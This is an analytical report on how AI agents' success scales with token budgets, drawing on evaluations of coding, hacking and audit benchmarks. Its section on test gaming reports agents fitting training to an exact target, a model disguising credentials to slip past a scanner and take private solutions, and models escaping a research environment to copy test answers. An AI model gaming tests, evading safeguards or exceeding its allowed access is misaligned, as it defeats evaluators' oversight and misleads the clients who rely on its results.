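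Evaluators also can't safely use a smaller model's gain per extra token to predict a larger model's. MIRI compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, at three effort settings. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents.

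### Budgets larger than those in training

A curve can also bend because an agent is given more compute than its training prepared it to use. Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which caps the compute spent on each task. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether performance keeps improving beyond that cap, and calls such improvement compute extrapolation. If a model trained with up to 100,000 reasoning tokens per task lacks this ability, it will do no better with a million tokens than with 100,000.

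Tillman defines N as the level such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used at most N each. He doesn't use the most compute spent on any one task, because a single enormous task would teach a model little. Compute extrapolation has a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the curve below N would predict. Suppose the score is 50% at N, and the curve fitted to smaller budgets predicts 80% at 8N. If the model actually scores 65% at 8N, the slope is 0.5, because the score rose 15 points instead of the predicted 30.

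Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, could not extrapolate in this way. He thinks AI companies began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. AISI's finding that models from November 2025 onwards could use much larger budgets fits this account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies trained the newer models on longer tasks and so raised N. Outsiders can't tell which is right because companies don't publish how much compute they use per training task. An evaluator therefore can't know whether small-budget and large-budget runs fall on the same side of N.

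Small-budget results may also fail to predict large-budget ones because longer runs force the agent to work from summaries of its record. In the earlier example, where the agent's record grows by 2,000 tokens per turn, a budget of 1 million tokens runs out after about 31 turns, when the record is only 62,000 tokens long. McFadyen's agents didn't start summarizing until the record reached 130,000 tokens. A 1-million-token run like this would end before the agent had to rely on its own summaries, which it must do for most of a 50-million-token run.

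### Plateaus in older and newer models

The evidence suggests that models level off at different budgets, so evaluators can't rely on a common budget to predict where improvement will stop. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest of their six models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On HLE without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by model generation.

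One or two runs can decide whether a curve counts as one of these plateaus. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling before the limit, which works out to less than 0.3 points for the doubling. Two successes during that doubling are enough to keep a curve from counting as flat on HLE, where each curve rests on 500 runs, and one is enough on FrontierMath, where each rests on 60.

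MIRI looked for plateaus over a longer period by grouping published results by half-year of release and averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use. The averages levelled off in every half-year, but usually at higher token counts in later ones. However, each level contains different models, so the averages may have levelled off because the models using the most tokens weren't the best ones, rather than because any single model had stopped improving. The best models' scores must also level off eventually on any test with a maximum score.

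A plateau in one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) reported that raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Two months later, AISI reported that about 8% of its own hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. The tasks and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but an evaluator who had reasonably settled on 2.5 million tokens after the first result would have missed the later successes.

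### What the horizon curve adds to the uncertainty

Evaluators can also use the time horizon to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. They measure how fast the horizon grows with the budget, extend that trend, and use the logistic curve to estimate the success rate on longer tasks. This works only if equal steps on the time scale represent equal steps in difficulty.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes breaks that condition. Suppose each doubling of the budget improves an agent by a fixed amount, and this improvement makes its horizon 1.5 times as long where the curve is steep. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast along the flat stretch, the same improvement makes the horizon 1.5^4, or about 5, times as long there. An evaluator who extrapolated from the growth on that stretch would greatly overestimate the horizon at larger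 budgets.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relation with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and assumed that all 26 AIs share its shape. They tested it by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincided for the strongest AIs. The flat stretch therefore matters most for weak AIs, or for strong ones on very small budgets.

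Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than those in METR's data could bring new flat or steep stretches. This is now a practical concern because METR has revised its task suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports results from the revised suite, which, according to Newsroom America, includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the original ones. A curve fitted to the old suite can't show how difficulty rises among these longer tasks.

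Errors in human completion times matter less if they affect all tasks alike. If every time is twice as long as it should be, both horizons double, and the ratio used to calculate the elasticity stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but couldn't test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons grow faster than estimated.

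*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes an error in the other direction. The longest task times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, and METR's are noisy, with about 80% of its experts' estimates falling within a factor of four of the true length. A rough correction for noise lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%.

AISI's tasks may not share these errors, but errors of this size would change its results substantially. Its recent model's horizon grew 6-fold with 20 times the tokens, an elasticity of 0.60. If the long tasks were really 1.5 times as long as recorded, the horizon would have grown 9-fold, an elasticity of 0.73, and making it ten times longer would take 23 times the tokens. If the longer horizon were really a third lower, the growth would have been 4-fold, an elasticity of 0.46, and the same tenfold increase would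 take about 145 times the tokens.

### One slope for both ends of the curve

Reliability is also hard to predict because the logistic curve uses a single slope to describe both how rarely an agent fails short tasks and how often it completes long ones. METR warns in its note on limits that better results on hard tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon.

Suppose an agent with a small budget has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A larger budget helps it with long tasks but not with short ones. If the new fit has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon falls to 22.5 minutes. The agent is no less reliable on half-hour tasks than before, but a client reading the 80% figure would think its reliability on them had fallen.

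METR's March analysis shows the same effect in real data, this time from changing results on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Fitting different reasonable curves also changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

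Giving all models the same slope reduces this instability. METR found that a shared slope predicted held-out tasks best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beat separate slopes on nearly all their measures. But with a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. Evaluators who used such a fit to compare budgets would therefore find that extra tokens lengthened both horizons in proportion, and they couldn't tell if an agent had become more able to succeed occasionally without becoming more dependable.

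### Fitting, interpolating and forecasting

A curve that fits existing results well may still predict badly. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four models of progress to METR's data and found that they fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that logistic and exponential curves rank AI models almost identically on mathematical programming problems, and it treats the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than an explanation of how AI models fail.

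Reliability can differ even when the fitted curve is the same. In three examples from Zhao, the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task, yet all three produce a horizon curve with a slope of 0.8, about the same as GPT-5's. For tasks at the 50% horizon, the chance that two runs both succeed is 33%, 36% and 43% respectively.

Interpolating means predicting results that lie inside the range of the data. The tests on held-out tasks by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian interpolate, since the held-out tasks were no longer than the rest. Evaluators also interpolate when they make capability curves by cutting long runs short, which can fill in the curve only below the largest budget. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, notes that its agents had no instructions to work within the smaller budgets on its curves.

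Most of the forecasts that people have checked extrapolate across model release dates rather than budgets. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits the horizon trend to earlier models and compares it with later ones. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, and in November METR put the leading models at around a 40-hour work week, though on a revised set of tasks.

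### A fair test of cheap runs

A similar test for budgets would start with a family of tasks that nobody had used to develop the prediction method. Evaluators would run a new model with, say, 1 million tokens per attempt and publish predictions for 5, 20 and 50 million, with a range for the total score and a probability of success on each task. They would run the model at the larger budgets only after publishing. These should be separate runs in which the agent is told its budget.

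The predictions should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as extending a straight line, assuming no further improvement, or reusing the previous model's score at 50 million tokens. Tasks that the agent already solves in small-budget runs should be scored separately, because predicting that it will solve them again is easy and would make any method look good.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs on each, because a fifth run on the same task often adds little. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task several times in METR's data, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and tasks of the same length had been equally hard.

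A test with 100 tasks could distinguish a trend that continues at large budgets from one that loses half its slope, but it couldn't confirm a prediction to within a few points. Suppose the agent solves 30 tasks with 1 million tokens, and a trend of 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget implies that it will solve 30 more at 50 million. If each unsolved task has the same chance of being solved, and the outcomes are independent, luck alone would move the result by about 8 tasks in either direction.

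It isn't clear that anyone has fully tested whether results from small budgets predict results at large ones. Jorgensen and colleagues come close by comparing censored runs with a full evaluation at 50 million tokens. Their result supports using small-budget runs to distinguish generations of models, which helps in deciding which models to evaluate in full. It doesn't establish that the same runs can predict how many of the unsolved tasks a model will complete with 50 times the budget, or how reliably.

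## Do the relations predict success on real coding work?

Coding is the professional work where token budgets are most likely to predict success, because an agent can run its code and get test results within seconds. Larger budgets let agents build larger programs that pass their tests. But the pass rate is a poor predictor of how much of the code a project would accept, and extra tokens may not increase that share much.

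### Weeks of work for a few hundred dollars

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, requires an agent to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The agent can run the original with any input, read the documentation and check its own version against some of the tests. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program must match the original's output exactly on all of them for the task to count as solved. The agent never sees about a third of these tests.

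Attempts at all but the largest programs had a budget of 1 billion tokens, 20 times the larger budget in AISI's comparison. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for analyzing evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At $120 an hour, the engineer would charge $9,600 to $81,600, so the agent cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much. The estimate of human time is very rough, though, since its upper end is 8.5 times its lower end.

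Clark (2026) quotes the fuller results released in June in the newsletter *Import AI 466*. The agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run each, and the best runs on four others passed over 99% of the tests. Gotree is one of those four. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for editing dates. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, whose original has 61,000 lines. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

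These counts show what models can achieve at best, since a task counts as solved after one good run by any model. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 56% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Failed runs typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The Decoder also reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, but the developers count one of them, pkl, as a success. The developers may be applying a looser standard than the official one, as they do for gotree.

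MirrorCode's developers also made an informal prediction about larger token budgets. In the preliminary April results, summarized in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), Opus 4.6 was still making progress on harder programs when its tokens ran out. The developers thought it would plausibly rebuild pkl with a higher budget. The newer Opus 4.7 had rebuilt pkl by June, but it remains unknown whether more tokens would have been enough for Opus 4.6.

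Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its results can't isolate the effect of the larger budget either, because Epoch AI also dropped the small programs and most of the programming languages when it raised the budget.

Few clients can give an agent a complete specification and an almost perfect verifier. Here the original program is both, since the agent can try any input and compare the outputs. The work may also be easier to divide than its length implies. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects agents to do worse on software work that a client couldn't hand to a huge team of people who each know little about the project. If gotree's work divided evenly among 40 commands, each would take a person 2 to 17 hours, which is close to the horizons agents already had.

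Epoch AI would reply that the agent also has to design a structure for the whole program. Pkl is better evidence of that than gotree, because the parts of a language depend on one another. Models may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they didn't appear to have memorized and failed to rebuild some that they did. Memorization therefore probably isn't the main explanation for the results.

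### When a person is the better buy

When a problem has a definite right answer, an agent can also use extra tokens to make a single submission more reliable. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write, check and revise solutions to programming competition problems. The model worked in 16 parallel threads with up to 16 rounds each, then submitted the solution that did best in its own checks. On 456 hard problems, this submission was correct about as often as a set of 16 ordinary answers contained at least one correct answer.

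The procedure used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Sixteen ordinary answers, at about 70,000 tokens each, would take 1.1 million, so replacing a perfect verifier with the model's own checks took about seven times as many tokens. Those checks were unusually good, since in training the model learned to recognize about 96% of right solutions, and about 89% of the solutions it accepted were right.

Many coding jobs have only better and worse results. AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, held in 2022, gave people two weeks to write a program that scores as many points as possible by drawing rectangles on a grid of dots. Researchers have since given the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, in five 24-hour runs each. Like the contestants, the agents could submit solutions and see their scores. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the researchers resumed any run that stopped early.

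To find out whether the agents were building on their earlier work or just benefiting from more tries, the researchers compared them with repeated sampling. Suppose one side makes k attempts and the other makes m, all equally good on average and equally variable. The best attempt is equally likely to be any of the k + m, so

chance that the first side wins = k / (k + m)

A side with twice as many attempts wins two times in three, which is odds of 2 to 1. Elo ratings convert odds into points, and odds of 10 to 1 equal 400 points. Each doubling of attempts adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120 points, so the rating from repeated sampling rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute. An agent that gains more than 120 points when its run doubles in length is making good use of what it has learned. If it gains less, the client would do better to pay for two shorter runs and keep the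 better result.

Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day their ratings had flattened and were rising more slowly than the reference line. The best contestants improved more slowly at first but kept gaining for days and finished far ahead.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the people, since contestants who improved late were more likely to finish in the top 10. The agents also had one day rather than 14, and this was a single contest with models that are now out of date. But the agents' curve flattened regardless of which people they were compared with. Extrapolating from their first few hours would have overestimated their progress over the rest of the day.

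A client needs to know when to stop paying for the agent and hire a person. METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent given the same money would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the person is above it.

METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two of them and used a language model to estimate the work behind each record. From this, it estimated that a further 1% speedup would take about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of about $2,500. It then had six models try to improve on a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, spending up to $10,000 per run on tokens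 and experiments.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. The table shows the two strongest models, with the last two rows calculated from METR's figures.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after repeated timing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of speedup the maintainer would accept | 60% | 50% |
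| Acceptable speedup | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Human cost of the acceptable speedup | $2,250 | $1,250 |

For $10,000, a person would have achieved a speedup of about 4%. The newer models' gains followed the familiar pattern of a roughly constant improvement per doubling of spending, but human gains grew in proportion to spending. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 therefore gives the agent only the improvement from one more doubling, while a person would add another 2%. An agent's gains can keep rising in a straight line on a logarithmic scale long after the extra spending has stopped being good value.

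The exact horizons depend heavily on how much a 1% speedup is assumed to cost people. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. METR notes in its review of agent metrics that the crossing point is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had 32 GPUs available all the time. METR expects a more economical setup to lower the cost but not to make the final speedup much larger.

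### From passing tests to acceptance

Most coding work isn't timed, and someone has to decide whether each change is good enough to add to the project. In open-source software, maintainers do this by reviewing pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes, and merging the ones they accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes to resolve 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

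The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any change came from. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection may reflect a reviewer's taste as well as a real fault.

Across the five models, the acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR also divided the acceptance rate by 0.68, to compare the agents with the human changes, and the gap was then 24.2 points. These two gaps are enough to calculate the average rates. With P for the pass rate and A for the acceptance rate, in percent:

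P − A = 34.9

P − A/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.47A = 10.7, so A is about 23% and P about 58%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. That share converts a pass rate into an acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = pass rate × share of passing work accepted

If maintainers accept 39% of the work that passes the tests, an agent that passes on 80% of tasks would have about 31% of its work accepted. Suppose a larger budget raises another agent's pass rate from 53% to 66%, roughly the gain on software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. At the same 39%, its acceptance rate would rise only from 21% to 26%, and the gap between passing and acceptance would widen from 32 points to 40. If the additional solutions were worse and maintainers accepted only 32% of all passing work, the acceptance rate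 would stay at about 21%.

The same correction greatly shortens horizons. Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. That sixfold drop is about as large as the gain AISI measured from 20 times as many tokens. The comparison is loose because AISI measured 80% horizons on hacking tasks, and the tasks in SWE-bench cover a narrow range of lengths.

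Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, problems an agent might fix if the maintainer asked. METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Tokens spent after a reviewer comments could therefore help more than the same number spent before.

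Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Such rejections don't explain METR's gap. When the maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests, they found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only 1 of 27 issues.

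Many of the solutions newer models produce still fail when they must also be well designed. Snorkel AI, an AI data company, runs Senior SWE-Bench, which reports a basic solve rate and a stricter rate that counts only well-designed solutions. The first two columns below come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), and the last column is the second divided by the first.

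| Model | Solved | Solved and well designed | Share of solutions well designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic rate but last on the stricter one. Fable 5 used far more tokens than Opus 4.8 and solved more tasks, but the same share of each model's solutions was well designed. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra tokens. It is consistent with the assumption in the calculation above that the accepted share stays the same as the pass rate rises.

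Later in July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie between Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 33 well-designed solutions each, although Sol's output tokens cost a third as much as Fable 5's. All three models succeeded on only 13 tasks, while at least one succeeded on 55. A client who could recognize good design would gain more from trying all three than from choosing the best one.

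Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives more recent scores, based on criteria that maintainers wrote. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score, so the results aren't acceptance rates. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

The benchmark's new version has stricter criteria than the previous one, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. On the old version, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%. On the new one, Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower and SWE-2 scored 26 points lower. Models that perform similarly on modest changes can perform very differently on larger ones, which makes it hard to extrapolate from short tasks.

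Success also depends heavily on whose code it is. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks involving Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. It failed all three runs of one task and succeeded in 97% of runs on the other 20 tasks.

In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the same model succeeded in only 38.8% of its attempts at ten tasks from companies' private code. The tasks involved areas such as billing and taxes, and each company had its own rules and conventions. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate, but a client with an old billing system shouldn't expect the model to be as reliable as it was on the Rails test.

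The problem persists in the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Do larger budgets lead to more test gaming?

The clearest sign that they do is the case described earlier, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the official repair far more often at its highest effort setting than at low effort. METR's NanoGPT runs contain milder cases. Opus 4.8 changed the training program to stop at the first check that touched the target, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once it came within about 0.001 of the target. Each change made training about 0.5% faster, by the agents' own measurements. The maintainer would have rejected both as too closely fitted to that exact target, but noted that some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.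 METR regards these changes as a special case of reward hacking.

A long search can also produce false gains by luck. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution. Suppose that none of an agent's variants is faster than the original, and that timing errors have a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of 10 variants will look about 0.5% faster on average, and the best of 650 about 0.9%. The agent's apparent progress therefore grows with its budget, even if it doesn't cheat. METR dealt with this by timing each promising solution at least 40 more times.

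OpenAI has described more serious behavior in models that work for long periods. Clark quotes the company as saying that such a model's persistence can lead it to "find and exploit weaknesses in its environment". One model tried to recover other systems' successful, privately submitted solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its access credentials to get past it.

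In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both less inclined than usual to refuse hacking requests, used a lot of compute to find a way out of OpenAI's research environment, then took test solutions from the database of Hugging Face, an AI company. These incidents show what a persistent agent can do, but not how quickly gaming increases with the compute budget.

That rate would also depend on how well the evaluator protects the tests. MirrorCode allows far more tokens than most coding tests, yet when Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded under the current setup. Hidden tests catch programs that store the expected answers, and scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program. A company could copy both precautions at little cost by keeping some tests back and running them where the agent has no access. It would still need a maintainer to read the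 code, because hidden tests can't show whether the design will be hard to maintain.

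## Do the relations hold for security and financial audits?

Higher reasoning effort greatly improved agents' work on prescribed financial audit procedures but did little to help them find flaws in blockchain programs. No published study appears to have fitted a time horizon to audits or tested the same agents on audits at several token budgets.

An auditor has to find every problem that matters and support each one with evidence. The client also needs a defensible statement that the auditor looked properly and found nothing else. But a missed flaw gives no signal to the client or the agent. A failed test shows that a coding agent's work is unfinished, but an auditing agent that has found three flaws has no similar sign of whether there is a fourth.

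### Searching without a stopping point

Suppose a program has ten flaws. On each pass through the code, an agent has a 0.5 chance of finding each of five obvious flaws and a 0.02 chance of finding each of five subtle ones. It also reports two false alarms per pass, always new ones. After k independent passes, the expected number of flaws found is

flaws found = 5 × (1 − 0.5^k) + 5 × (1 − 0.98^k)

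| Passes | Flaws found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2 | 57% | almost zero |
| 10 | 5.9 | 20 | 23% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 200 | 4% | 49% |

Ten passes find nearly all the obvious flaws. After that, the agent finds a subtle flaw only occasionally, but it keeps raising false alarms at the same rate. It would need about 230 passes for a 95% chance of finding all ten flaws, and would raise about 450 false alarms along the way. At half an hour per report, a person would need over 100 hours to check the reports from even 100 passes.

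The agent can't conclude that it has found every flaw just because several passes in a row turn up nothing new. About four flaws remain after ten passes, yet 44% of the time the agent finds nothing new in the next ten.

A perfect verifier for findings would remove all 200 false alarms and keep the 9.3 real flaws. But it can judge only what the agent reports, so it can't detect flaws the agent missed. With an imperfect verifier, false alarms still build up, because the agent continues after the first accepted result, whereas it stops there when retrying a coding task. If the verifier accepts 95% of real flaws and 10% of false alarms, the client receives 8.9 real flaws and 20 false alarms after 100 passes.

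One way to estimate what an agent misses is to plant known flaws and count how many it finds, though this helps only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones. Most audit benchmarks similarly use either planted errors or flaws that people have already found.

### Finding flaws in smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money directly, so an attack can cause an immediate and irreversible loss. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) quotes Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded a company that audits these contracts, as saying that "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit".

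OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench from 117 serious flaws in 40 past audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes, in which an agent must report the known flaws in a program, repair them without breaking anything else, or attack an isolated copy.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on attacks and, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, 41.5% on repairs. The best agent in the original evaluation detected 45.6% of the flaws. The modes use different subsets of the flaws, so the scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also noticed that agents did best at attacks, where they could keep trying until they had drained the funds, but sometimes stopped after the first flaw when asked to find flaws.

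Low repair scores mostly reflect the difficulty of finding the flaw. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of flaws when the evaluators told it which mechanism was broken. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites this result from the original study.

Peng and colleagues then tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and effort setting on a version with 120 flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.5%, and the next best agent found 37.5%. In one project, no agent found either of the two known flaws. Opus 4.6 described the affected part of the program as secure, a statement a client would rely on.

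The study also compared effort settings. The last column comes from a second test on 22 real attacks that happened after all the models were released.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex on recent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.2% | 27.5% | 54.5% |
| Medium | 25.8% | 21.7% | 45.5% |
| High | 28.3% | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| Highest | 28.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.2's improvement was only five more flaws out of 120, and GPT-5.3-Codex shows no consistent trend. Most combinations had only one run, so chance could explain differences of this size. Hacking tasks showed steady gains, and the contrast fits the idea that agents need a signal to make good use of compute. But effort settings don't force an agent to keep looking, so a larger token budget combined with an instruction to continue might still help.

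On the recent attacks, the best agent identified 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on. All or nearly all agents found six of the 22 flaws, and no agent found four others. Eight agents with one run each are too few to distinguish a flaw that agents never find from one they find 5% of the time, since all eight runs would miss the latter two times in three. Extra runs would help only with flaws that agents sometimes find.

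Five agents each tried to exploit all 22 flaws, and all 110 attempts failed. A working attack would be strong proof that a reported flaw is real, but a client who required one would have received none of the flaws that the agents correctly identified.

Better instructions may help more than repeated passes. Gao and colleagues collected 83 "skills", folders of written guidance that an agent can open during an audit. With these available, GPT-5.5's detection score on EVMbench rose by 22.8% without extra computation. Of seven combinations of model and scaffold, only the one with GPT-5.5 used the skills in every audit. In the worked example, if guidance raised the chance of finding each subtle flaw from 0.02 to 0.10 per pass, ten passes would find 8.3 flaws instead of 5.9.

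### What detection scores leave out

EVMbench doesn't penalize false alarms, because OpenAI can't reliably tell whether a reported flaw that isn't on the human auditors' list is real. An agent could therefore score higher just by reporting more flaws.

The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the list and found at least four flaws listed as serious that nobody could exploit in practice. Removing four flaws would put Opus 4.6's score between 45.7% and 49.1%, depending on how many of them it had reported, so these errors don't change the overall conclusion.

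*LogicScan* (2026) counts false alarms. A language model without additional analysis tools raised 40 on one set of contracts with no recorded flaws. LogicScan's own method, which adds further checks, still produced 75 false alarms in total, about half of them on contracts that simply departed from a usual design.

False alarms can be even more common in financial statements. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took the published accounts of 43 large US companies and planted a single numerical error in some copies, such as a cash figure on the balance sheet that no longer matched the cash flow statement. The models received a checklist of relationships to examine in 43 clean statements and 62 with errors.

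Nine of 14 model runs flagged 95 to 100% of the clean statements, so a warning from one of them is almost no evidence that the accounts contain an error. One run caught every planted error and raised no false alarms among 43 statements, though that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. When Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in real accounts, the same model missed 13 of the 62 errors.

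### More reasoning on prescribed procedures

Financial audits have no built-in stopping point, and auditors handle this partly by planning. They first assess where a serious error is most likely, then choose procedures that address those risks. They document each procedure in a workpaper, usually a spreadsheet, with what they examined and concluded.

Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the job in *FinancialAuditBench*, working with the company Modus Audit. They created six fictional audits, averaging 179 files each, and gave agents 45 blank workpapers to complete. The agents received the audit plan, the assessed risks and the procedures. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the reference answers. A workpaper passed only if it satisfied every applicable check, about ten on average.

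GPT-6 Astra completed each workpaper eight times at five effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Workpapers that passed | Average share of checks passed | Cost per workpaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.6% | 85.7% | $1.32 |
| Medium | 43.6% | 91.0% | $2.96 |
| High | 55.0% | 92.7% | $3.97 |
| Extra high | 59.4% | 94.2% | $4.49 |
| Maximum | 71.1% | 95.8% | $8.27 |

The pass rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling of cost, and was still rising by 13 points per doubling at the last step. In AISI's example for hacking tasks, the rise was about 5 points per doubling of tokens. The extra cost is small compared with the cost of the estimated 2 to 12 hours an auditor needs per workpaper.

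This is the best evidence that compute helps with audits, but it comes from work with a clear list of steps. An agent can use the list to see which procedures it hasn't completed, but it has no such list when looking for unknown flaws in a program. The test measures how well agents carry out an audit plan, but not whether the plan would catch every serious error.

Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort, passed 69% of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44% of the workpapers and failed all eight on 13%. If every workpaper had been equally difficult, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of them. Its successes are therefore concentrated on certain workpapers, as GPT-5's were on certain METR tasks.

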